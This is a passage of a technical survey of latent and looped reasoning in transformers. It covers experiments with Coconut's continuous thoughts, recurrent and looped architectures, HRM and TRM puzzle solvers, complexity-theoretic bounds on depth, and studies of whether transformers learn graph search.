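*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 and three newer models on ProsQA with Coconut's method, then removing their thoughts. The models lost at most one percentage point of accuracy. Decoding the hidden states into words showed that the final answer already dominated at the first step. The models had apparently found it in a single forward pass and then copied it from thought to thought.

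By contrast, small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA relied on their continuous thoughts. A four-layer model scored 96.2% with them and 16.0% without them. Continuous thoughts can therefore help solve this kind of puzzle, but a pretrained model has an easier way to reach the answer, and Coconut's training does nothing to stop the model from using it.

Arithmetic is harder to do in one pass. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained their own Coconut models from GPT-2. Removing the thoughts left ProsQA accuracy at about 98% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Part of that drop may occur because the training didn't include this situation. Another of their Coconut models, trained on a random mixture of the curriculum's stages, scored 30.8% on GSM8K with its thoughts and 39.1% without them, perhaps because it went back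 to writing out its steps when they were removed.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped latent thoughts between questions. On MMLU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.9% with its own thoughts and 61.0% with those from other questions. Swapping written reasoning in the same way lowered its score from 62.8% to 43.4%. This is weaker evidence against latent reasoning than it looks, because the models had learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA and MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so the thoughts may not have helped much even before the swap.

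### Training without waiting for the previous token

A standard transformer trains quickly because the whole text is available from the start, which lets each layer process every position at the same time. Coconut loses this advantage because the input for its third thought doesn't exist until the second has gone through every layer. Training with n thoughts therefore takes n + 1 sequential forward passes. That is tolerable for six thoughts, but a model that carried a state through every token of a 4,000-token document would need 4,000 passes.

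Most of the 2026 designs get around this by approximating the carried states and then correcting them. They run the whole text through the model several times, and each pass uses the states that the previous pass computed:

s(t, k) = F(x(t), s(t − 1, k − 1))

Here x(t) is the token at position t, s(t, k) is the state that position t sends to the next position after pass k, and F is the model, including its attention to earlier positions. In the first pass, incoming states are zero. Each further pass moves information one position along, and the exact token-by-token computation is a fixed point of the procedure. Matching that computation exactly could take as many passes as there are tokens, but in practice developers use between one and six. When the trained model writes text, it produces tokens one at a time, so the previous token's state is already available and reusing it takes almost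 no extra computation.

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison used this method to compare extra positions with extra layers (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*). Their models feed each token's final hidden state into the computation for the next token, and the researchers added one continuous thought after every token. To process the thought, the model runs through its layers a second time, as it would in a second loop, but the result also passes to the next token.

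The scores here are in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. At the largest matched training budget, the model with thoughts scored 0.718, a two-loop transformer 0.729, and a standard transformer with twice as many layers 0.717. At the smallest budget, the two-loop transformer scored 0.777 and the model with thoughts 0.783. In a separate test, removing the link that passes the thought on to the next token worsened the score from 0.783 to 0.792.

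In Huang, He and colleagues' 16- and 20-layer models, one thought per token brought 83% and 95% of the improvement from doubling the number of layers, with about half the parameters. Microsoft's web page for the study gives 67% and 81%, so the exact share is uncertain. They measured only how well the models predict text, so it is unclear whether the thoughts help with reasoning.

Other designs pass a state along with each written token, without adding extra positions. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) combines the previous token's final hidden state with the next token's embedding. Its 1-billion-parameter models matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. But the final state may be a poor choice to pass on, because it mainly serves to predict a token that the next position receives anyway. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues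 (2026) tried each block of layers as the source and got the best predictions from one just below the top. Their design lets every layer select from the outputs of the deeper layers at the previous position. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1% more arithmetic per token.

### Adding a carried state to an existing model

All these models learned to use the carried state during pretraining. Adding a carried state to a model that has already been trained is harder, because the first layer expects a token embedding and any other input disrupts its computation. *The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) puts the carried state in a separate vector that runs through the network alongside the usual one. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the two vectors and adds its output to both. The weight on the new vector starts at zero,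 so the altered model initially computes exactly what the original did. The change adds only 2,752 parameters to a model of 4.2 billion.

After both models were trained on the same 5 billion tokens, the altered model beat the standard one by 13 points on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and by 7 points on the 2024 set. Its solutions were also 9% shorter on both sets. Each token of fine-tuning took 2.9 times as much computation, but the altered model still led on competition maths when it was fine-tuned with less computation than the standard one. On a broader set of tests, its advantage disappeared at equal computation.

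Approximating the recurrence during training also caused problems. When Cai and colleagues evaluated eight versions with two passes, the one trained with two passes had the lowest loss, but it did no better than a standard model when it followed the exact recurrence, as it does in use. Training with six passes and backpropagating through only the last two solved the problem, much as truncated backpropagation pushes looped models towards fixed points. In reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a version that approximated the states with three passes fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Reusing the exact states the model had computed while answering prevented the collapse.

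Cai and colleagues also give clearer evidence than Coconut does that the carried state does some of the reasoning. They trained a model on solutions in which meaningless filler tokens replaced part of the text, then had it answer GSM8K questions without writing any reasoning. It got 21% right when it answered immediately and 40% after 1,024 filler tokens. A standard model with the same training gained nothing from the filler, and neither did the altered model when they set its carried state to zero. They used only one training seed for this experiment.

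Despite these gains, each token probably adds far fewer useful steps than the model's 32 layers allow. A thousand tokens could in principle chain together 32,000 layer applications, but the layers read the carried state most strongly in the middle of the network and write to it mostly below layer 20.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes keeping the exact recurrence in training and parallelizing the rest as much as possible. First, 48 encoder layers process all the known text at once. Then 48 decoder layers process it one token at a time, starting each token from the previous token's final state. After t tokens, the longest chain of computation has passed through 48t decoder layers. Zhang would keep the hardware busy by processing many texts in parallel. As of September 2026, this was a proposal without demonstrated gains in reasoning or efficiency.

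A model can also work on all its latent thoughts in parallel instead of producing them one after another. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on maths in models above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap grew with size. Their system, LOTUS, puts a block of blank positions between the question and the answer and loops the whole model over all of them at once. Training compares the result at each position with the corresponding token of a written solution. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS came within a point of written reasoning on GSM8K and finished the reasoning phase 2.5 times faster. However, it needs written solutions for training, and the number of blank positions is fixed in advance.

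### Revising a whole answer at once

LOTUS revises a draft of the reasoning, while HRM and TRM revise a draft of the answer itself. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) tests its network, HRM, on Sudoku, on finding the best path through 30 × 30 mazes, and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. HRM reads the entire grid and fills in every cell of the answer together. It has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples, without any pretraining on text.

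HRM contains two small transformers that run at different speeds. The low-level one updates its state several times, then the high-level one updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both with a single two-layer network, TRM, which has at most 7 million parameters. If x is the puzzle, y the current answer and z a working state, TRM's network f computes

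z ← f(z, y + x), several times

y ← f(y, z), once

and then starts again. With six updates of z for each update of y, three such cycles amount to 42 layer applications.

After each round of cycles, the training program compares the current answer with the correct grid and adjusts the weights. The next round starts from the y and z that the last one produced, but backpropagation doesn't reach into earlier rounds. So the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives. With 42 layer applications per round, 16 rounds give an effective depth of 672 without a 672-layer backward pass. Within a round, HRM backpropagates only through the last update of each module. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), TRM also backpropagates through the updates of z that led up to the final answer.

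A written chain of thought can correct an earlier mistake only by adding more text, while these networks can change any cell in any round. Text diffusion models also have this advantage, because they revise a whole passage of tokens over several steps.

TRM scored 87% on a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for HRM, and 85% on the mazes, compared with 75%. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC puzzles, TRM scored 45% and HRM 40%. TRM scored 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In 2025 these ARC scores were higher than those of most large language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but frontier models have since overtaken them. The comparison was not quite even, because the small networks had trained on the example grids of the same puzzles they were tested on.

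HRM's hierarchy turned out to matter little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, analyzed HRM in August 2025 and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in place of the two modules. Repeatedly refining the answer made a much larger difference. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that HRM and simpler recurrent transformers both got closer to the correct grid over 16 rounds, while networks without this recurrence stayed at more than 30 wrong cells.

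TRM's results are also evidence against the hierarchy, since one network did better than two. Splitting the working state into more levels lowered TRM's Sudoku score from 87.4% to 77.6%. Keeping the answer separate from the working state does seem to help, though nobody is sure why. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes one conjecture, that the separate answer mainly gives the network access to its earlier steps. The researchers who proposed it built a version with a single state, which receives information from the start of the round at every update.

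## Which problems become solvable when depth can grow?

Looping, continuous thoughts and repeated revision all lengthen the chain of computation behind an answer. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, can show which problems become solvable as that chain gets longer. The results depend on how fast the number of steps grows with input length, and most rest on unproven conjectures.

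### Circuits and their depth

Theorists usually compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit passes bits through a network of simple gates, without loops, and the last gate outputs the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds to total computation. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the number of steps that must run in sequence. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), circuits suit transformers better than the grammars and automata of classical language theory do, because transformers compute in parallel to a fixed depth.

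A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists consider families with one circuit for each input length n. They sort problems into classes by how fast the depth has to grow with n. In all the classes below, the size is polynomial, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | Depth of the circuits | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Fixed, with majority gates | Does a string have more ones than zeros? |
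| NC1 | Proportional to log n, with at most two inputs per gate | Is a formula built from AND, OR and NOT true? |
| NC | Proportional to some power of log n | Does a route connect two points in a network? |
| P | Limited only by the size | What does a given circuit output? |

Each class contains the ones above it. TC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits with majority gates whose depth is proportional to log n. TC2 allows depth proportional to (log n)², and so on. All of these classes lie within NC. For an input of 1,000 bits, log₂ n is about 10 and its square about 100, so many processors can solve problems in NC much faster than one can. P probably also contains problems that stay slow however many processors share the work.

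### The ceiling for a fixed number of layers

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) build on their 2023 proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth with majority gates. Such a circuit can do the arithmetic of one layer in a fixed number of steps, so a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of a fixed number of layers. Longer vectors and blank padding tokens don't let the transformer solve problems outside TC0 if vector length and the number of tokens grow only polynomially with input length.

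The proof assumes that each number inside the network has on the order of log n bits, about enough to store a position in a text of n tokens (17 bits for 131,072 tokens). Some limit is necessary because a number with unlimited digits could hold an entire document. If the number of bits stays fixed as the text gets longer, the ceiling is lower. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, prove that a fixed-precision transformer encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, cannot recognise all strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, although a TC0 circuit can.

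Proving that a problem is too hard for a fixed-depth transformer requires showing that it lies outside TC0. Theorists believe that NC1 contains such problems, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the question as open and fundamental. The AI-generated proofs of late 2026 don't seem to have settled it. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) doesn't list it among its results in theoretical computer science. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof of a major conjecture about algebraic circuits offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

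Wide belief among theorists is also slightly weaker evidence than it was. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. The theorems about looped transformers don't assume that hypothesis, but looping would lose part of its theoretical advantage if TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal.

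### Doubling the reach with each loop

Merrill and Sabharwal study transformers that repeat their middle layers about log₂ n times on an input of length n. These models have the same three parts as Huginn and use the same weights for inputs of every length. The paper proves that they can solve graph connectivity and recognize regular languages, two kinds of problem that lie outside TC0 if the conjecture holds.

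Graph connectivity asks whether a path leads from one point (a vertex) to another along given links (edges). Take a path of 16 edges, with vertices numbered 0 to 16. The obvious method starts at vertex 0 and moves one edge further each round, so it needs 16 rounds. A faster method keeps track of every pair of vertices, not just those that vertex 0 can reach. It starts with the pairs that an edge joins. In each round, it marks i and j as connected if some vertex k lies between them:

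reach(i, j) after round r + 1 = for some k, reach(i, k) and reach(k, j) after round r

In the first round, 0→1 and 1→2 combine into 0→2, and the other pairs of consecutive edges along the path combine the same way. In the second, 0→2 and 2→4 combine into 0→4. Shorter paths aren't lost, because every vertex counts as reaching itself.

| Round | Farthest vertex reached from 0, one edge at a time | Farthest vertex reached from 0, doubling |
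|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | |

Four rounds cover a path of 16 edges, and 20 rounds would cover a path of a million. This extends the doubling method for chains of pointers to graphs in which a vertex can have many outgoing edges.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each round is one loop through two layers. The first layer checks every combination of i, k and j, and the second combines the results for each pair. The model also needs 17 entry layers to work out which vertices each position represents, and one exit layer to look up the answer. Doubling reduces serial depth but requires far more parallel work. Each combination of i, k and j has its own blank padding token, so a graph with n vertices needs n³ of them. The path with 17 vertices needs 4,913, whereas the obvious method only has to remember which vertex it has reached.

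A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Suppose a ball starts under the first of five cups, and each symbol in a string stands for a way of shuffling them. The strings that return the ball to its starting position form a regular language. Following the ball through 1,024 shuffles one at a time takes 1,024 steps. Because two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, a network can instead combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in the same way until only one is left, which takes ten rounds.

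For an input of 1,024 symbols, the looped transformer for this task runs its eight repeated layers in ten rounds and then its nine final layers once, for a total of 89 layer applications. If every layer can have its own weights, each round needs only about four layers, and the total falls to 45.

To see whether training comes close to these numbers, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers without loops to combine rearrangements of five objects. They measured the longest sequence on which each size of model stayed at least 95% accurate, using the best of several training runs. That length doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers, close to the four layers per doubling in the construction. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven symbols to the length. So the predicted advantage of depth over width appears in trained networks, at least on this task.

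### From logarithmic to polynomial depth

In a second paper, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal identify exactly which problems transformers can solve with padding and looping. With a fixed depth and polynomially many padding tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Adding log n loops extends this to exactly the problems in TC1, (log n)² loops to those in TC2, and so on. If the number of loops can be any power of log n, they can solve every problem in NC.

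Padding tokens serve as storage. To check a statement about three positions in a text, for example, a model can give each combination of positions its own token and evaluate them all at once. Loops supply the depth. In the proof, the model translates a problem into a circuit description, then evaluates that circuit one layer of gates at a time. Even with lower numerical precision, where the number of bits per value stays fixed, the same loop counts give the corresponding classes of circuits without majority gates, according to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026).

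Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with enough loops, a looped transformer can act as a general-purpose computer. The input holds the program and its data, and each loop carries out an instruction. The transformer's memory is limited by the length of its sequence. With polynomially many positions and loops, it can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time.

A looped transformer can also imitate a chain of thought. Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that T loops can simulate T written steps, according to the summary in Xu and Sato's *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025). One way to picture this is to put blank positions after the prompt and let each loop fill in the next one with a hidden vector, instead of the token a chain-of-thought model would have written. The simulation works only if the chain of thought is deterministic, meaning that the model always writes its most likely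 token.

Imitating written steps with loops can take much more computation. With a 1,000-token prompt and 1,000 written steps, a standard model with a key-value cache processes about 2,000 positions once each. A looped model that recomputes all 2,000 positions in each of 1,000 loops processes two million. Xu and Sato argue that the two can still take a similar amount of time, since writing one token at a time leaves most of the hardware idle while data loads from memory. That is less true when a server uses the idle hardware for other users' requests.

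### Loops against written steps

T loops can do whatever T deterministic written steps can, which left open whether they can do more. Xu and Sato describe a computation as a graph in which each node is a small operation and the arrows show which results each operation uses. A chain of thought can write the nodes' results one by one, so the number of steps it needs depends on the size of the graph. A looped model can compute all the nodes at one level together, so the number of loops it needs depends on the graph's depth. For example, combining 16 shuffles in pairs takes 15 operations arranged in four levels, so a chain of thought needs 15 steps while a looped model needs four loops.

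Loops therefore have the biggest advantage on computations that are wide and shallow. Looping saves no steps when repeatedly squaring a number, because each result is needed for the next and the computation graph has as many levels as operations. A looped model also needs room to store all the results of a level. In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato assume that these fit into the positions of the input. Their follow-up, *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), drops this assumption but lets the number of weights grow with the size of the whole computation. Both papers also allow a different model for each input length, so we can conclude less from them about what one trained model could do than from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems.

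According to the follow-up paper, which adds Coconut to the comparison, Coconut has the same power as a looped transformer. In the table below, hidden vectors, padding or both can grow polynomially with the input.

| Number of steps for an input of length n | Problems solvable with loops | Problems solvable with deterministic written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | TC0 | TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | TC1 | TC0 |
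| Proportional to (log n)² | TC2 | At most TC1 |
| Polynomial in n | P | P |

Writing log n steps doesn't let a fixed-depth transformer solve any new problems, because there are so few texts it could write. If it writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, only 1,024 texts are possible, and a circuit can examine them all at the same time. For each text, the circuit checks whether the model would have written the first token, the second token given the first, and so on. Exactly one text passes every check, and the circuit reads the answer from it. One round of parallel checks therefore replaces ten sequential steps. This method doesn't work for a loop, which changes the hidden vectors at every position, because those vectors can take far too many values for a circuit to list.

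The argument is sound, but these classes fit real models only loosely. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, there are about n¹⁷ texts of log₂ n tokens. That is polynomial, so it counts as feasible in theory, but nobody could build a circuit of that size for even a short prompt. A few written steps may therefore help a real model a great deal even though they add no power in theory.

The theory also ranks whole classes of problems better than it places particular problems. Xu and Sato's first paper lists parsing with a fixed context-free grammar, which allows nested phrases, as something that (log n)² loops can do and (log n)² written steps cannot. But according to Merrill and Sabharwal, this problem is in AC1, a class within TC1, so the upper bound for written steps doesn't rule it out.

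Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four problems that parallelise well. In the word problem, the model combines 64 elements of a group, which is like working out the result of 64 shuffles in a row. Edit distance is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one string into another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
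|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped model's jump on the word problem fits the doubling method well, since log₂ 64 is 6. With eight steps each, the looped model beats chain of thought on every task. With 64 written steps, chain of thought beats the best looped result on graph connectivity and edit distance. The comparison counts steps rather than computation. Also, the models with few written steps were trained on shortened versions of longer solutions, which may have lowered their scores.

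### When written steps have the advantage

Xu and Sato also prove that written steps have an advantage for estimates that rely on chance. For example, counting how many settings of 50 switches satisfy at least one of a list of conditions would take too long if every setting had to be checked, but a well-designed random sample gives a good estimate. A chain of thought can draw that sample because the model picks its tokens at random and then reads them back. The loops between two tokens involve no chance, so a model that reasons only in its loops needs a deterministic method.

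The theorem assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one. This is unproved, and many complexity theorists expect the opposite, because standard conjectures imply that deterministic algorithms can replace randomised ones with at most a polynomial slowdown. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that randomness doesn't let algorithms with logarithmic memory solve more problems, though this doesn't settle the question for polynomial time. A developer could also give a looped model random numbers, and Huginn already starts from random noise.

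This difference appeared in practice when Xu and Sato trained models to produce random colourings of a graph. The chain-of-thought model came closer to choosing evenly among all valid colourings, while the looped model repeatedly produced colourings from a smaller set.

A chain of thought has an advantage on long computations that can't be parallelised, because each written step takes little compute and the text also serves as memory that grows as the work goes on. In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that loops and padding are less powerful than a chain of thought when the number of loops grows only as a power of log n, where n is the input length, and the number of written steps can grow polynomially in n.

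Whether log n loops can solve a logic puzzle depends on how many conditions its rules can have. Each rule in Coconut's ProsQA puzzles has one condition, so every puzzle is a graph connectivity problem, which log n loops can solve. If rules can have two conditions, as in "if A and B, then C", working out what follows is one of the hardest problems in P. Unless NC and P are equal, no fixed power of log n loops is enough for that problem, and the model needs many more steps of some kind.

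### What the theorems leave out

The theorems apply only if the number of loops grows with the input. GLM-5.4 uses two loops and Ouro uses at most four, so their depth is bounded and a single forward pass stays in TC0. A standard transformer with enough separate layers could do the same computation.

Real inputs have a maximum length, though, so a fixed depth can be enough for them. Merrill and Sabharwal's formulas imply that some 32-layer transformer can recognise any given regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and that another can solve connectivity for graphs of up to 128 vertices. (They give 107 symbols instead of 64, but that figure omits a rounding step.) With 80 layers, the limits rise to 262,144 symbols and 2.1 billion vertices. These graph sizes consider only depth, but solving connectivity this way also requires padding tokens: 2.1 million for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸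 for 2.1 billion.

For the same reason, more depth doesn't make exponential search feasible. Suppose a puzzle has 40 switches, and each move flips some of them to try to reach a target setting. The puzzle has 2⁴⁰ settings, or about a trillion. Doubling would take 40 loops to find out whether a solution exists. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, the whole network would be only 98 layers deep, about as deep as current frontier models are thought to be, but it would need about 10³⁶ padding tokens. A looped model with polynomially many positions and loops does a polynomial amount of work, so it cannot try exponentially many options and must find a shortcut or leave most of them out. For 3-SAT, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that something faster than exponential search exists, but nobody has found a polynomial method, and Computational Complexity describes P versus NP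 as still far from being resolved.

The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention that looks only at the best-matching positions. A trained network can approximate this on inputs of a given length, but the approximation fails on longer ones. Xu and Sato's theorem gives Coconut and looped transformers equal expressive power, but in their experiments they found looped transformers easier to train and used only those, with a staged curriculum for some of the tasks.

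## Can looped models learn to search?

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether a standard fixed-depth transformer can be trained to search a graph. Each prompt lists the one-way links of a graph with no cycles, then names a start vertex and a goal. The model must name the next vertex on a route from the start to the goal. Finding a proof in a simple logic is the same task. For example, given rules such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" and "if Alice is warm-blooded, then Alice can shiver", proving that Alice the mammal can shiver requires choosing which rule to apply first.

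A wrong first step can lead to a dead end, so the model has to look ahead within a single forward pass. Saparov and colleagues measured a puzzle's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search to tell whether a first step is right.

Ordinary random graphs were poor training material because most have a lookahead of only 1 or 2. A model trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of 5. Saparov and colleagues therefore wrote a generator that made every lookahead equally common and removed patterns that a heuristic could exploit. A six-layer model trained on 883 million examples from this generator, with up to 41 vertices each, solved nearly all the test puzzles, including those from random graphs. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also solve puzzles with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

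### The algorithm inside the trained network

To find out how the model did this, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. For each attention step that mattered, they altered the prompt to see what information the step relied on. They then linked these steps back through the layers to the input.

In almost all cases, the result fitted an algorithm called path merging. The position for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from that vertex. In each layer, a position looks up a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. If vertex 1 has vertex 3 in its set, and vertex 3 has vertex 5, then vertex 1 gains vertex 5. All positions do this at once, so the sets can double in size with every layer, as in the doubling method for graph connectivity. The same analysis found no such algorithm in an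 untrained network.

The trained model often merged smaller sets than it could have. It had more layers than its training puzzles required, so it could learn to solve them without using each layer fully. This probably explains why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed beyond 14.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, bigger models reached a mediocre solution sooner but were not clearly better at finding the correct one.

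Letting the model write out its search helped only partly. The model used depth-first search, following one branch until it got stuck, then backing up to try another. Three layers were enough to learn the next step of this procedure, but learning still became harder as graphs grew. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers won't learn this task with standard training. That is a lot to infer from such small networks, and they acknowledge that much larger models or different training methods might succeed.

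### What later work has changed

Later studies attributed more of the failure to the training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that has to decide whether two vertices are connected. They proved that L layers are enough if no two connected vertices are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. Training graphs within this limit push the model towards the correct algorithm. Graphs beyond it push the model towards a heuristic that counts each vertex's links, since vertices with many links are more likely to be connected. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the limit, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

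This suggests a remedy for some failures, but it doesn't explain those of Saparov and colleagues, whose models had enough depth but didn't learn to use it. Even if the sets only double with each layer, eight layers can cover paths of 256 steps, far longer than any path in a graph with a few dozen vertices.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, are more optimistic about written search. They prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search on any directed graph, including graphs with cycles. They also prove that an idealised form of training, with a suitable curriculum, can teach it to do so, and that the trained model then works on graphs that weren't in its training data. A model with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead before it chooses a branch, which is 5 steps with five layers and 33 with eight. Looking further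 ahead doesn't guarantee a shorter search, because the goal may still be out of range. The learning proof covers only two layers, so it doesn't show that training will produce this look-ahead.

### Reusing a step instead of learning it again

In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the network has to relearn how to merge sets in every layer. A looped transformer could learn the step once and repeat it. Saparov and colleagues suggest looped transformers as a possible remedy but didn't train any. Xu and Sato's looped models did well on graph connectivity, but a score alone doesn't show which procedure a model learned.

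*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) gives more detailed evidence about reuse, from a task that requires a model to chain facts stored in its weights. For example, to complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Kohli and colleagues trained every model from scratch on invented facts of this kind. The prompt names a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model must give the final entity without writing the intermediate ones.

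The first experiment had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The models learned every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question during training. The two-step test questions combined only these facts. A four-layer transformer without loops failed completely. Running the same four layers twice produced some correct answers after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and running them four times did so after about 2,000. An unlooped transformer with eight layers, which does the same amount of computation per question as four layers run twice, never answered any correctly.

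The reason seems to be where each network stores its facts. A standard transformer looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. Training on two-step questions leads it to store the facts in those questions in the later layers too, but nothing in training leads it to do this for a fact it has only seen alone. Kohli and colleagues decoded the hidden states and found that the eight-layer model identified the intermediate entity for the new questions only around layer 7, too late to look up the second fact. The looped model uses the same layers in its second pass, so every fact is available for the second step.

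The second experiment used longer chains. Training added three-step questions once the model had mastered two-step ones, then four-step questions, and so on until the model could not learn the next length. A four-layer model without loops learned chains of at most two or three steps. Running the same layers six times raised the limit to 13 steps, and running them eight times raised it to 16. With more loops than in training, these two models could answer questions of up to 17 and 24 steps, respectively. Unlooped transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth, and none could answer questions longer than those it had learned.

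The model trained with a varying number of loops needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four facts, but few additional training steps to reach chains of 19. This is what we would expect if the model had found a general rule for taking the next step in a chain.

In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 facts did well on chains of 80, but only the last few relations affected their answers. Kohli and colleagues found this by replacing individual hidden states with those from other questions. Different starting points in that data could lead to the same entity, so after many steps the start hardly mattered. The researchers then rebuilt the data so that each relation led from different entities to different entities, which forced the model to follow the whole chain.

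The final results are good evidence that loops help a network learn a reusable step, although the networks were small and the training was fragile. Kohli and colleagues had to set the initial weights so that each loop left the hidden state unchanged at first. With ordinary initial weights, five runs of the same model behaved very differently, and one didn't benefit from extra loops. Too many loops could also make a correct answer worse.

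### Many branches in one vector

Continuous thoughts could let a model follow several paths at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use them to explore every branch of a graph in parallel. Each thought is a superposition, a sum of the embeddings of all the vertices found so far.

Suppose a graph has four vertices, with links from A to B, from A to C and from C to D, and the model has to find out whether A leads to D. In the construction, each vertex has an embedding of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The thoughts are then

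t₀ = A

t₁ = (A + B + C) / √3

t₂ = (A + B + C + D) / √4

The division keeps each thought at length 1. To check for D, the model takes the dot product of the thought and D's embedding. This gives 0 for t₁ and 1/2 for t₂, so two thoughts are enough to find D. A model that writes out its steps has to choose between B and C, and if it chooses B, it reaches a dead end and has to go back.

Each link in the prompt consists of its source, its target and a closing marker. The first of the two layers copies the source and target into unused parts of the marker's vector. In the second layer, the current thought attends to all markers whose source it contains and adds their targets. The feed-forward network then removes stray traces of other vertices and evens out the weights. The result becomes the next thought.

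The number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance, in edges, between any two connected vertices. Zhu, Hao and colleagues cite a method that needs on the order of n² written steps for a graph with n vertices. Ma and Sojoudi's construction narrows this gap by using depth-first search, which enters and leaves each vertex at most once and so takes at most about 2n written steps. For a graph with 100 vertices and a diameter of 10, that is at most about 200 written steps, compared with 10 thoughts.

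Unlike path merging, this method advances only one link per thought, but it tracks only the vertices reachable from the start, whereas path merging stores a set for every vertex. The vector must be wide enough to distinguish the vertices in the sum. With 100 vertices, each has a weight of just 1/10.

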